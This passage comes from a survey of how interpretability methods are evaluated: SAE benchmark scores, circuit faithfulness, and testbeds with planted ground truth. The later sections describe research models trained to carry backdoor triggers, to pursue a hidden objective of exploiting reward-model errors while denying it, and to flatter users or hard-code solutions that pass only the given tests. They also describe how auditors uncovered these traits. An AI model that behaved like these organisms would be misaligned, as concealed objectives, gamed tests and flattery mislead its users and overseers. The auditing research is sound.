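SCR looks acceptable at its standard setting, also 10, with a correlation of +0.65. Yet the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A developer who kept improving an SAE's SCR score could therefore end up moving away from the correct features. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs generally scored worse. (There was no negative control for SCR, because the rare features almost never occurred together often enough to build one.)

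These results affect an earlier comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, in which Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than other designs but came first on five of eight measures. Two of those five were TPP and SCR. Of the other three, only sparse probing is supported by tests on Chanin's artificial features.

### Do the results carry over to a language model?

Chanin also followed four SAEs through training on Gemma-2-2B. Nobody knows their true quality, but a score that falls as training continues is suspect. SCR fell for all four SAEs when 500 latents were removed, which fits its negative correlation with true quality on artificial features. At the standard setting, it fell for two of the four.

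The two tests conflict for TPP. During training, TPP rose for all four SAEs at the standard setting, where it was unrelated to MCC, but fell for all four with 500 latents removed, where its correlation with MCC was +0.60. Either the artificial features are a poor guide to how TPP behaves on Gemma, or a rising score during training is a poor sign of validity. Both results are reasons to distrust TPP, but they differ on which setting is worse.

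The results also depend on the artificial data. Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of SynthSAEBench. SCR's correlation with MCC at its standard setting was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were active more often. Each figure comes from five trained SAEs and one random set of tasks, so noise may explain part of the difference. The correlation for sparse probing on single features varied just as much, from 0.00 to +1.00, though Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relation between sparsity and MCC in that version. In two of the versions, sparse probing also tracked quality on the rare features, so it no longer passed its negative control.

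### Scores that need real text

Two SAEBench scores have no equivalent on artificial activations. Automated interpretation measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts the latent's activity, but an artificial feature is only a direction and has no meaning to describe. RAVEL needs a model that has learned facts, because it tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing another. For example, a successful change might make the model place Paris in Japan while it still answers that Parisians speak French.

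Although Gemma's true features are unknown, Chanin could still check these scores by damaging copies of an SAE trained on Gemma, because the damaged copies are certainly worse than the original.

| Score | Original | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
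| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Shuffling the directions ruined the SAE's reconstructions but did not change its sparse probing or automated interpretation scores, which depend only on when latents are active. TPP and SCR, the least reliable scores on artificial features, did detect the damage, but telling a working SAE from a broken one is much easier than ranking several working ones. Random weights lowered the automated interpretation score only from 0.790 to 0.694, consistent with Heap and colleagues' finding that automated interpretation often fails to distinguish trained networks from random ones.

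*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses known labels, rather than known features, to test scores for verbal descriptions of neurons. It starts with labels that mark where a concept occurs. One test removes some correct labels, the other adds wrong ones, and both check whether the score falls. Adding labels imitates a description that is too general. If a neuron responds to dogs, a score that only measures how much of the neuron's activity the description covers would be as high for "animals" as for "dogs". Most of the scores failed at least one of the two tests.

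### When the scores disagree

Researchers might worry less about the faults of each proxy if several proxies ranked SAEs alike. Chanin compared the rankings on two sets of four Gemma SAEs. The average rank correlation between scores was +0.44 in the first set, which mixed two designs and two levels of sparsity, and +0.08 in the second, which contained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single training setting. Even the one-latent and ten-latent versions of sparse probing had a correlation of −0.4 with each other.

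These averages are rough because each set has only four SAEs. Even if the scores had agreed, they could all have been wrong in the same way. But most proposed improvements to SAEs are small changes like those in the second set, where the SAE that ranks best depends largely on which score is used.

Chanin trained each of the four Matryoshka variants three times to see which scores could reliably distinguish them. Only seven of 34 could, and four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is therefore one of the most repeatable scores, even though *Sparse but Wrong* shows that it can favour the wrong SAE.

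### Faithfulness scores for circuits

Researchers face the same problem with circuits. They usually check a circuit by ablating everything outside it, which gives a score called faithfulness. For the name task in GPT-2 Small, faithfulness is the gap between the circuit's raw scores for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's gap.

The circuit that researchers found by hand originally scored 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the details of the test, such as whether to ablate components or edges, what to replace them with, and which tokens to ablate them at. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

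The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's gaps on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On a few real prompts, the score reached tens of thousands of percent.

As with the compiled models, the kind of ablation partly defines what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues suggest ablating with zeros if the circuit should include how the model determines that a name comes next, and with averages if it should only explain which name. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports results for several kinds of ablation. *MIB* scores a circuit's performance separately from its match to the full model, because a single score can confuse the two. The first score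 rises with performance, even above 100%, while the second counts any departure from the full model as an error.

A faithfulness test should accept true circuits and reject false ones. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, contained most of what produced it, and had no unnecessary parts. The circuits hard-coded into a model met these standards, which is evidence that true circuits pass, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. But the 85 perfect sub-networks in Méloux and colleagues' XOR network suggest that false circuits can pass too.

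Geng and colleagues extended their comparison of equal-sized circuits beyond altered copies to circuits found by four discovery methods. They tested four tasks in small pretrained language models, using values from other inputs as replacements. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that matched fewer of the full model's answers on new prompts scored higher on faithfulness. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of between one and two percentage points of agreement.

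Using several scores did not remove the problem. In about 8% of comparisons on those four tasks, counting all three kinds of replacement, the worse circuit did better on three different faithfulness scores. Geng and colleagues suspect that replacing everything outside a circuit gives its components unfamiliar inputs, which disrupt some circuits more than others. When they restored some of the original signals around both circuits, the ranking was corrected in 96 of 100 wrongly ranked pairs. They tried up to 50 random restorations per pair, which makes a lucky success more likely, but each success had to hold on new prompts. The restored signals may also have supplied information that a circuit could not compute itself.

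In their tests on InterpBench, where the true circuits are available, the discovery method EAP-IG found many different circuits of the same size as the known one. On average, these circuits matched the full model's answers better than the known circuit on nine of the ten tasks and equally well on the tenth. The known circuits probably contained some unused edges, since Geng and colleagues had kept every outgoing connection of each component, and EAP-IG could include more useful edges instead. Still, a researcher who chose the circuit that best reproduced the model's answers would usually not have chosen the one built into the model.

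## Planted backdoors, hidden behaviours and decision rules

The remaining kind of testbed is a model organism, a model that researchers train to have a particular trait, such as recommending used cars and rejecting new ones. They know what it does and when, but not which components are responsible or whether it uses the rule they intended.

Without a known circuit, researchers can't score a method by counting the components it identifies correctly. Instead, they measure whether someone using the method discovers the planted trait. The result depends on the method, how well the investigator uses it, and how much the investigator could have learned without it, for instance by asking the model. Early tests did little to separate these influences.

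### Trojans in an image classifier

A trojan, or backdoor, is a planted link between a trigger in the input and a wrong output. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 of them in a standard image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They altered or relabelled a small share of the training images and trained the network further on the result. The trojans had three kinds of trigger:

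- **Patches** were small pictures pasted into an image. A smiley emoji, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles** were textures applied to the whole image. Elephant skin made it answer "ice cream".
- **Natural features** were ordinary objects already in the photograph. A fork made it answer "cicada".

The patches and styles worked on 82% to 100% of test images, and the natural features on 31% to 43%.

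Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the network's answer. They gave each method images with a patch and measured how closely the parts it marked matched the patch's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image and does not use the network. The only method that consistently beat it was occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes.

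Attribution methods also need an image that contains the trigger, and someone looking for an unknown fault may not have one. Feature synthesis methods avoid this problem by generating images that push the network towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two of their own. For each method, they showed the generated images to 100 people, who tried to pick the true trigger from eight options.

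Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and no method helped people succeed more than half the time on average. None worked for the styles. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, but the lead over the best single method was not statistically significant.

Casper and colleagues warn that networks tend to learn trojans very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find than trojans. They also hesitate to dismiss a method that fails, because they used only 12 trojans and one type of question.

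A later competition used the same trojans and added four secret ones. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that the entries set a new record, but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remained difficult. *TextCAVs* (2024) describes the third-placed entry, a method that ranks written concepts by how strongly they push the network towards a category. Its developers used it to identify all four secret trojans.

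### Casper's two secret rules

In 2023 Stephen Casper published two small networks and challenged researchers to work out the rules used to label their training data. He thought interpretability researchers too often chose problems that suited their methods, and he wanted to set problems the solvers had not picked. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, as Casper recounts in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*.

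The first network sorted images of handwritten digits into two groups. Casper's rule compared each image with one picture. Images that were very similar to it or very different from it went into one group, and everything in between went into the other. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found that some neurons detected the picture and others detected its opposite, and that activity in either set put an image in the first group. Casper called their result a clear win for interpretability.

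The second network, a transformer with one layer, labelled pairs of whole numbers. Its builder's rule for the labels combined several inequalities with a remainder from division. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the network produced its labels but did not recover the rule. They argued that nobody could recover it from this network, which had mostly memorised examples and filled in the gaps between them. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk". The network labelled about 97% of unseen pairs correctly, so a network can be highly accurate without having learned its builder's rule.

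Casper had also published the comparison picture for the first network as a hint. One person used it to find the rule by trying inputs, without examining the network's internals. A correct answer on this testbed therefore did not necessarily show that interpretability had succeeded, and the same problem affects tests on language models.

### A blind audit of a language model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, even if users would not want it. Reward models are networks that imitate human ratings and score a chatbot's answers during training.

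Marks and colleagues built the model in three steps.

1. They trained it on artificial documents describing 52 fictional errors that reward models make. One error was to favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the errors.
3. They checked that it also exploited the other five, along with new errors that it read about in a news article in the prompt.

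The last step matters because a model could have learned 47 separate habits with no objective connecting them. Such a model would be unlikely to exploit errors that training had never rewarded it for exploiting. Marks and colleagues also trained the model not to disclose its objective when asked.

The four teams did not know the objective or how the model had acquired it. To succeed, a team had to trace one of the model's odd behaviours to the supposed errors of reward models and identify more than 90% of those errors. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about these errors.

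| Team | Access | Result | Elapsed working hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data, SAEs allowed | Succeeded | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data, SAEs allowed | Succeeded | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Succeeded | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failed | More than 14 | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the artificial documents, which made up 0.01% of one of the text collections they received. On team 1, one researcher checked which SAE features were active on a sentence about an AI model with concerning behaviours. One of these features was also active on text about errors in reward models, which led the researcher directly to the documents.

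Team 3 never used its access to the weights. It wrote the opening words of the model's replies, let the model continue, and noticed repeated references to reward models and to a study from Oxford. The team was about to search the data for those terms when a search for a fictional person's name turned up one of the documents. Marks and colleagues consider that shortcut an unintended result of how they had generated the text.

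Access to the training data therefore explains the results better than access to the network's internals. In a follow-up study, Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search for text with a similar meaning could have replaced the SAEs in the fastest team's solution, although SAEs did better in some other cases. Team 4's failure shows that the objective was not obvious from conversation, but it could still be discovered that way, because the model would describe the Oxford study and list the errors if asked about it directly.

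The game's results are not enough to rank auditing methods, because only four teams took part and they differed in size and experience. The game may also have been unrealistically easy for teams with access to the data, because the key facts appeared explicitly in the documents. In a real model, an unwanted objective might instead come from many weak influences spread across training.

### AuditBench

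Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator so that they could repeat each audit many times.

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour in two ways, with conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which makes four models for each behaviour.

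The investigating agent could always chat with the model and change the model's general instructions. In 12 of the 13 configurations, it also had one extra tool. At the end, the agent listed up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit succeeded if another language model judged that any of them was correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran every combination of model and tool 16 times.

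Four of the extra tools were black-box, and three of those got text from the model in different ways. In prefilling, the agent writes the start of the model's reply; in user sampling, the model writes the user's next message; and in text completion, the model continues text outside any conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues also made "scaffolded" versions of these three, in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results. The fourth black-box tool gave the agent transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program.

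| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

These figures come from the current version of the paper. When Sheshadri and colleagues announced the benchmark in March 2026, they reported rates of about 37% for chat alone and above 50% for the two best tools.

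The remaining five tools were white-box, and their results were mixed. One gave the agent SAE features. Another was the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into predicted tokens. A third used activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The last two used steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change what the model writes.

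The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker training against disclosure. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models trained with conversations. They lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against disclosure. Steering models towards honesty had the lowest success rate, 22.3% across all 56 models.

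A tool that works on one version of a planted trait may fail on another. In the hardest group, which combined training on conversations with the stronger training against disclosure, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) similarly reports that a white-box method that compares a model's weights before and after the extra training greatly improved results on document-trained models but did little for those trained on conversations. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also found that the training method strongly affects how easily white-box methods reveal a planted trait.

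#### From evidence to a correct answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without an agent, whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often didn't use their tools. In two-thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents had prefilling, they often started the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to come up with good prompts.

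Some tools also misled the agents. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct that they had not engaged in, and agents spent time investigating these false confessions. Agents with Petri's transcripts relied on them too heavily and missed behaviours that they would probably have found by chatting with the model. The agent identified a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with chat alone, but in only 37 with the transcripts.

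Lastly, agents failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model dealt with impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its active SAE features included one for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about code and puzzles. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but agents mistook it for a tendency to please the user.

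SAEs helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing particular laws, and the agent discovered this in one of 16 audits by chatting with the model and in eight of 16 using SAE features. But it also discovered this in 15 of 16 audits using scaffolded prefilling and in 15 of 16 using scaffolded text completion, so it didn't need access to the model's internals.

The comparison also gives the scaffolded tools an advantage, because they could generate new prompts suited to the investigation, while the SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools used a fixed set of 50 general prompts. AuditBench therefore compares complete tools and can't separately measure how much the activations reveal beyond the model's replies.

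#### Checking that the behaviour is there

A planted behaviour can serve as ground truth only if the model learned it in training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 of their models displayed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model. They also released versions based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, and *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 of these. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than the ordinary Qwen model, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

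Only seven of the 13 passed, so an audit may fail because of the testbed. An agent can also find a real flaw and get no credit for it, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the flaws that Llama already had.

### Pando

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much white-box methods add to what an investigator can learn from a model's replies. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by known rules, and controlled how many replies the investigator could see and whether the model would explain its decisions truthfully.

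#### The elicitation confounder

If an agent with an SAE identifies a model's hidden rule, but the model would have stated the rule when asked, the success is weak evidence for the SAE. The SAE may only have led the agent to ask a better question. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder and express it as a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions of a model's decisions.

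Let *D* be the examples of the model's decisions that the investigator has seen, *V* the model's explanation of them, and *W* the output of a white-box tool. The investigator has to predict the model's decision *Y* on a new input *X*. Write Acc\*(*D*, *V*) for the accuracy of the best possible predictor that uses the examples and the explanation, and Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) for the best one that also uses the tool. Then

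0 ≤ Acc\*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc\*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √( ½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*) )

The term *I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision, on average, for someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If a truthful explanation already lets that person predict the decision with certainty, *I* is zero and the tool can't improve accuracy.

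The proof has three steps.

1. If the probability of "yes" is *p*, the best guess is correct with probability ½ + |*p* − ½|. At *p* = 0.7, for example, guessing "yes" is right 70% of the time.
2. The tool's output changes *p*. The gain in accuracy can't be larger than the average size of this change.
3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how far *p* can move on average, given the amount of information in the tool's output.

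For example, suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.7 without the tool. The tool's output raises it to 0.9 two times out of three and lowers it to 0.3 otherwise. The best guess is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second, or about 83% on average, which is a gain of 13 percentage points. The mutual information is about 0.19 (in natural units), so the formula allows a gain of up to 31 points. The bound is therefore loose, and is mainly useful for showing when a gain is impossible.

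The lower limit is zero because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool. Real agents are not ideal predictors, so some tools in AuditBench made them less successful.

#### Rules and explanations

Each Pando model decides either whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates policy. Every input has ten fields. For a car, five are categories with two possible values, such as new or used, and five are numbers, such as price. The model's rule is a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result determines what to test next. A tree's depth is the number of fields it tests on the way to a decision, and ranges from one to four.

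A rule of depth two might first check whether a car is used and then check its price. The model answers yes if the car is used and costs less than $50,000, or if it is new and costs more than $50,000.

Zhong and colleagues trained copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, on 100,000 examples each. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new inputs. There were three explanation conditions:

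- **No explanation:** the training examples contained only the decisions.
- **Faithful explanation:** each decision came with a short reason taken from the true rule.
- **Unfaithful explanation:** each decision was still correct, but the reason came from a different rule that used none of the same fields.

Zhong and colleagues trained 20 models for each combination of three explanation conditions, four depths and three types of decision, or 720 models in total.

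In the test, an agent received ten random inputs with the Pando model's decisions and, in most cases, the output of one method run on those same inputs. GPT-5.1 used this material to write a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule to the remaining 90 inputs. Accuracy is the share of GPT-4.1's answers that matched the Pando model's decisions. Only the extra output varied, so a difference in accuracy should reflect how useful that output was.

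For the prompting baseline, Zhong and colleagues gave the model its decision followed by the word "because" and had it continue the text. The gradient method measured how much a small change in each word's representation would affect the balance between "yes" and "no", then summed the results for each field. Relevance patching works similarly but changes the rules for tracing influence back through the network.

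#### What helped to predict decisions

The table shows average accuracy across all depths and decision types. The 90% confidence intervals are about two percentage points either side.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
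| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When explanations were faithful, prompting did at least as well as any white-box method. When explanations were absent or false, relevance patching did best, followed by the plain gradient. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing made little or no difference. False explanations misled the prompting agent, which included fields from the false rule more often than chance would predict. The other agents did not do this to a significant extent.

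Faithful explanations did not bring accuracy close to 100%, probably because each covers only the branch of the tree that its input followed. A tree of depth four has 16 branches, and the agent saw ten explanations of at most ten tokens each.

The formula describes the benefit of adding a tool to an explanation, but in the experiment only the prompting agent received explanations. The table therefore compares explanations and tools as alternatives, and does not show how much relevance patching would help an agent that already had a faithful explanation.

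Relevance patching identified the fields that mattered much better than its accuracy suggests. Zhong and colleagues used the F1 score to compare the fields in each agent's rule with those in the true rule. Relevance patching with no explanation scored 78.4%, compared with 61.6% for the examples alone. An agent that knows the right fields still has to work out the thresholds and how the tests fit together. A tree of depth four uses four fields but contains 15 tests, far too many to work out from ten examples.

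This is also why depth matters so much. With relevance patching and no explanation, accuracy fell from 96.6% at depth one to 60.8% at depth four, where the examples alone gave 57.2%. Across depths, relevance patching's lead over the examples alone was largest at depth two, at 6.5 points. With three examples instead of ten, its lead rose to about ten points when explanations were absent or false.

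Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that had no access to the model's internals. It generated 200,000 possible decision trees, kept those consistent with the ten examples, and predicted by majority vote. It reached 77.1% with no explanation and 78.5% with unfaithful explanations, and the second figure is almost level with relevance patching. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a decision tree. Still, an agent that reasoned better about the examples might get much of the same gain without white-box access.

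#### Why gradients worked and other readouts did not

To find out what each method was responding to, Zhong and colleagues analysed the scores it gave to the five categorical fields in the 80 car models trained without explanations. They calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which field was being scored, how much more depended on the field's value, and how much more depended on whether the rule used the field.

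| Method | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Most active SAE features | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| SAE features weighted towards rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Only the last column is useful for finding the rule. For example, the average relevance patching score for a car's colour was 1.8 when the rule ignored colour and 10.0 when the rule used it. The logit lens scores for colour were −4.2 and −3.7 respectively. Price had a higher logit lens score than either of these even when the rule ignored price, so an agent comparing the fields would think price mattered more than colour.

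The same problem appears in the SAE's feature descriptions. One model's rule was to buy any used car. When the model was given a used BMW, the active features included ones for BMW cars, vehicle safety and the condition of goods. These all fit the input, but the agent couldn't tell which features affected the decision and which were active only because the text mentioned their subject. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the methods show how the model represents the task, while gradients show what influences its decision.

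The evidence is weaker for SAEs than for the logit lens, because the SAE scores depended on whether a feature's written description mentioned the field. A feature that tracked the right field but had a poor description contributed nothing. The SAEs and the transcoders used for circuit tracing also came from Gemma Scope, a public collection made for Gemma 2 before this extra training, so they may have lacked features for the new rules. Zhong and colleagues tried to reduce this mismatch by mixing general text into the training data, but the results for these methods did not improve.

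Gradients also had an advantage because every field that could matter appeared by name or value in the input, so a method that scores words could point directly at the answer. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a real model's decision might depend on something the input expresses only indirectly. Gradients are not always reliable on testbeds either. EAP, a gradient-based method, did poorly in Gupta and colleagues' first comparison on InterpBench.

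Zhong and colleagues argue that a method that fails on Pando is unlikely to succeed in a real audit, which would be harder. This seems reasonable for the tools as they tested them, but less convincing for SAEs in general, since an SAE trained on the altered model might do better.

#### How hard is a rule?

Depth is an imperfect measure of a rule's difficulty, since two rules of the same depth can differ greatly. If a depth-three rule nearly always gives the same answer as a test of a single field, an agent could predict most of the rule's decisions without discovering the other two fields.

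*How to train your model organism* (2026) measured this by finding the best accuracy that any single-field rule could reach on each model's inputs. This accuracy fell as depth increased, as expected, but depth did not fully account for it. It was also strongly related to how well every agent recovered the true rule. One group of models may therefore seem easier to interpret than another because its rules happened to be simpler, even if the depths match. Pando's main comparison avoids this problem because it tested every method on the same models.

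#### An automated search for a better method

Zhong and colleagues also used Pando to test whether an AI agent could improve on existing methods. They had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, develop and evaluate 78 versions of the investigating agent over about 25 hours. The final version combined relevance patching with better prompts and a program that proposed simple candidate rules.

On the car models used for development, accuracy rose from 80.7% with relevance patching alone to 82.7%. On the other two kinds of decision, it rose from 79.2% to 80.6%. Both gains are within the margin of error, though the agent also became somewhat better at identifying the right fields. The agent tried SAE features, attention weights and other internal signals, but found none that improved on gradients.

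## In what sense the mechanism is known

The builders of a Pando model know its decision rule but not how its weights implement it, while the builders of a compiled transformer know both. What a score against the ground truth means therefore depends on how much of the mechanism the testbed's builders specified.

### Levels of ground truth

Researchers can know the answer at six levels:

- **Weights:** what each number in the network is for. Anyone with a copy of a network can read the numbers, so only their purpose is in question.
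- **Circuit:** which components and connections carry out the task.
- **Causal model:** which intermediate variables the network computes and how each depends on the others. A causal model predicts what happens when someone changes a variable partway through.
- **Features:** which properties the activations represent, and in which directions.
- **Input–output rule:** which output the network gives for each input.
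- **Behaviour:** a general tendency, such as flattering the user, that doesn't determine the exact output.

A causal model determines the input–output rule, but many causal models can produce the same rule.

| Testbed | What the builder fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled transformer | Every level | Which edges count as the circuit, since this depends on the kind of ablation |
| Network trained towards a circuit | The rule, and a causal model tied to chosen components | The weights, the exact edges and how each component does its step |
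| Artificial activations | The features | Any computation, since no network uses the features |
| Network trained only on a rule's answers | The rule, on nearly all inputs | The causal model, circuit, features and weights |
| Model with a planted behaviour | The behaviour | The exact rule and everything inside the model |

Some of these entries hold only under certain conditions. For example, the causal model of an InterpBench network describes swaps between inputs well, but sometimes fails when researchers set components to zero.

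### Two programs for exclusive-or

Here are two ways to compute the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, A and B:

- **Program 1** computes P = (A or B) and Q = not (A and B), and returns (P and Q).
- **Program 2** computes R = (A and not B) and S = (B and not A), and returns (R or S).

| A, B | P | Q | Program 1 returns | R | S | Program 2 returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
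| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The programs produce the same output on every input, but an interchange intervention can distinguish them. With (1, 1) as the base input and (1, 0) as the source input, the intervention sets each program's first variable to the value it has on the source input.

1. On the source input, P and R are both 1.
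2. On the base input, Q and S are both 0.
3. Program 1 now returns (1 and 0), which is 0. Program 2 returns (1 or 0), which is 1.

Of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, the programs give different outputs on six when the first variable is swapped. A test that used only the other ten pairs would not detect the difference.

Suppose a network runs Program 1 and an interpretability method returns Program 2. Program 2 predicts every output correctly but is wrong about the mechanism, which matters to anyone who wants to change the network. For example, if a researcher holds the first variable at 0, the network returns 0 for every input, whereas Program 2 would still return 1 for (0, 1).

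In a small enough network, it is clear which program is running. Suppose one network has two hidden units, ReLU(A + B) and ReLU(A + B − 1), and answers "true" when the first minus twice the second is above ½. This network runs Program 1. It can't be running Program 2, because R has to differ between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and those inputs produce the same hidden activations. A second network has the units ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(B − A), and answers "true" when their sum is above ½. This network runs Program 2. It can't be running Program 1, because P differs between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and those inputs produce the same hidden activations.

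### Does a larger network have one mechanism?

A network with more neurons can have several candidate explanations, as Méloux and colleagues found in their XOR networks. Fewer than 2% of the networks in their wider experiments had exactly one minimal placement for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which have three neurons each, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the circuit with the fewest components still left more than one.

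A network may have a single true mechanism even when several explanations pass the tests, because some of those explanations may be false and the true ones may be compatible. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit as a separate network, with everything else removed, so a circuit could pass even if the full network relied on other parts. They also counted two placements of the same algorithm as incompatible, but a network with redundant parts may compute a variable twice, in which case both placements are correct but incomplete.

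The results therefore show that the tests are too weak to identify a mechanism, but Méloux and colleagues leave open whether one exists. They suggest stricter tests that account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. They also discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only needs to help people predict or control the network, so having several is no problem. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that use different underlying quantities and make identical predictions.

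### Maps that can match any algorithm

To test whether a network runs a given algorithm, a researcher needs a map from each of the algorithm's variables to the place where the network stores it. The simplest map assigns each variable to particular neurons. A linear map can also assign a variable to a direction across many neurons. Some evidence suggests that networks store certain information in more complicated ways, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps.

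Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on the map, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof needs five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
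4. The network has enough neurons and layers to lay out the algorithm's variables in order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the proof works because every layer still contains the whole input. A flexible map can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables from it. After a swap, the map can produce activations that make the network output whatever the algorithm predicts. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

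This result does not apply to the two-unit XOR networks because they break the second condition. Once a layer has erased the difference between (0, 1) and (1, 0), no map can recover it. But most networks do not erase such differences. Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost never lose information about their input, assuming unlimited numerical precision.

Their experiments went further than the theorem, because they found perfect matches even in networks that could not do the task. The task was name completion, and the algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. The maps were neural networks trained to make interchange interventions come out as the algorithm predicts. They reached 100% accuracy on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm, less accurately, to trained models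 with 31 million and 70 million parameters, neither of which had learned the task.

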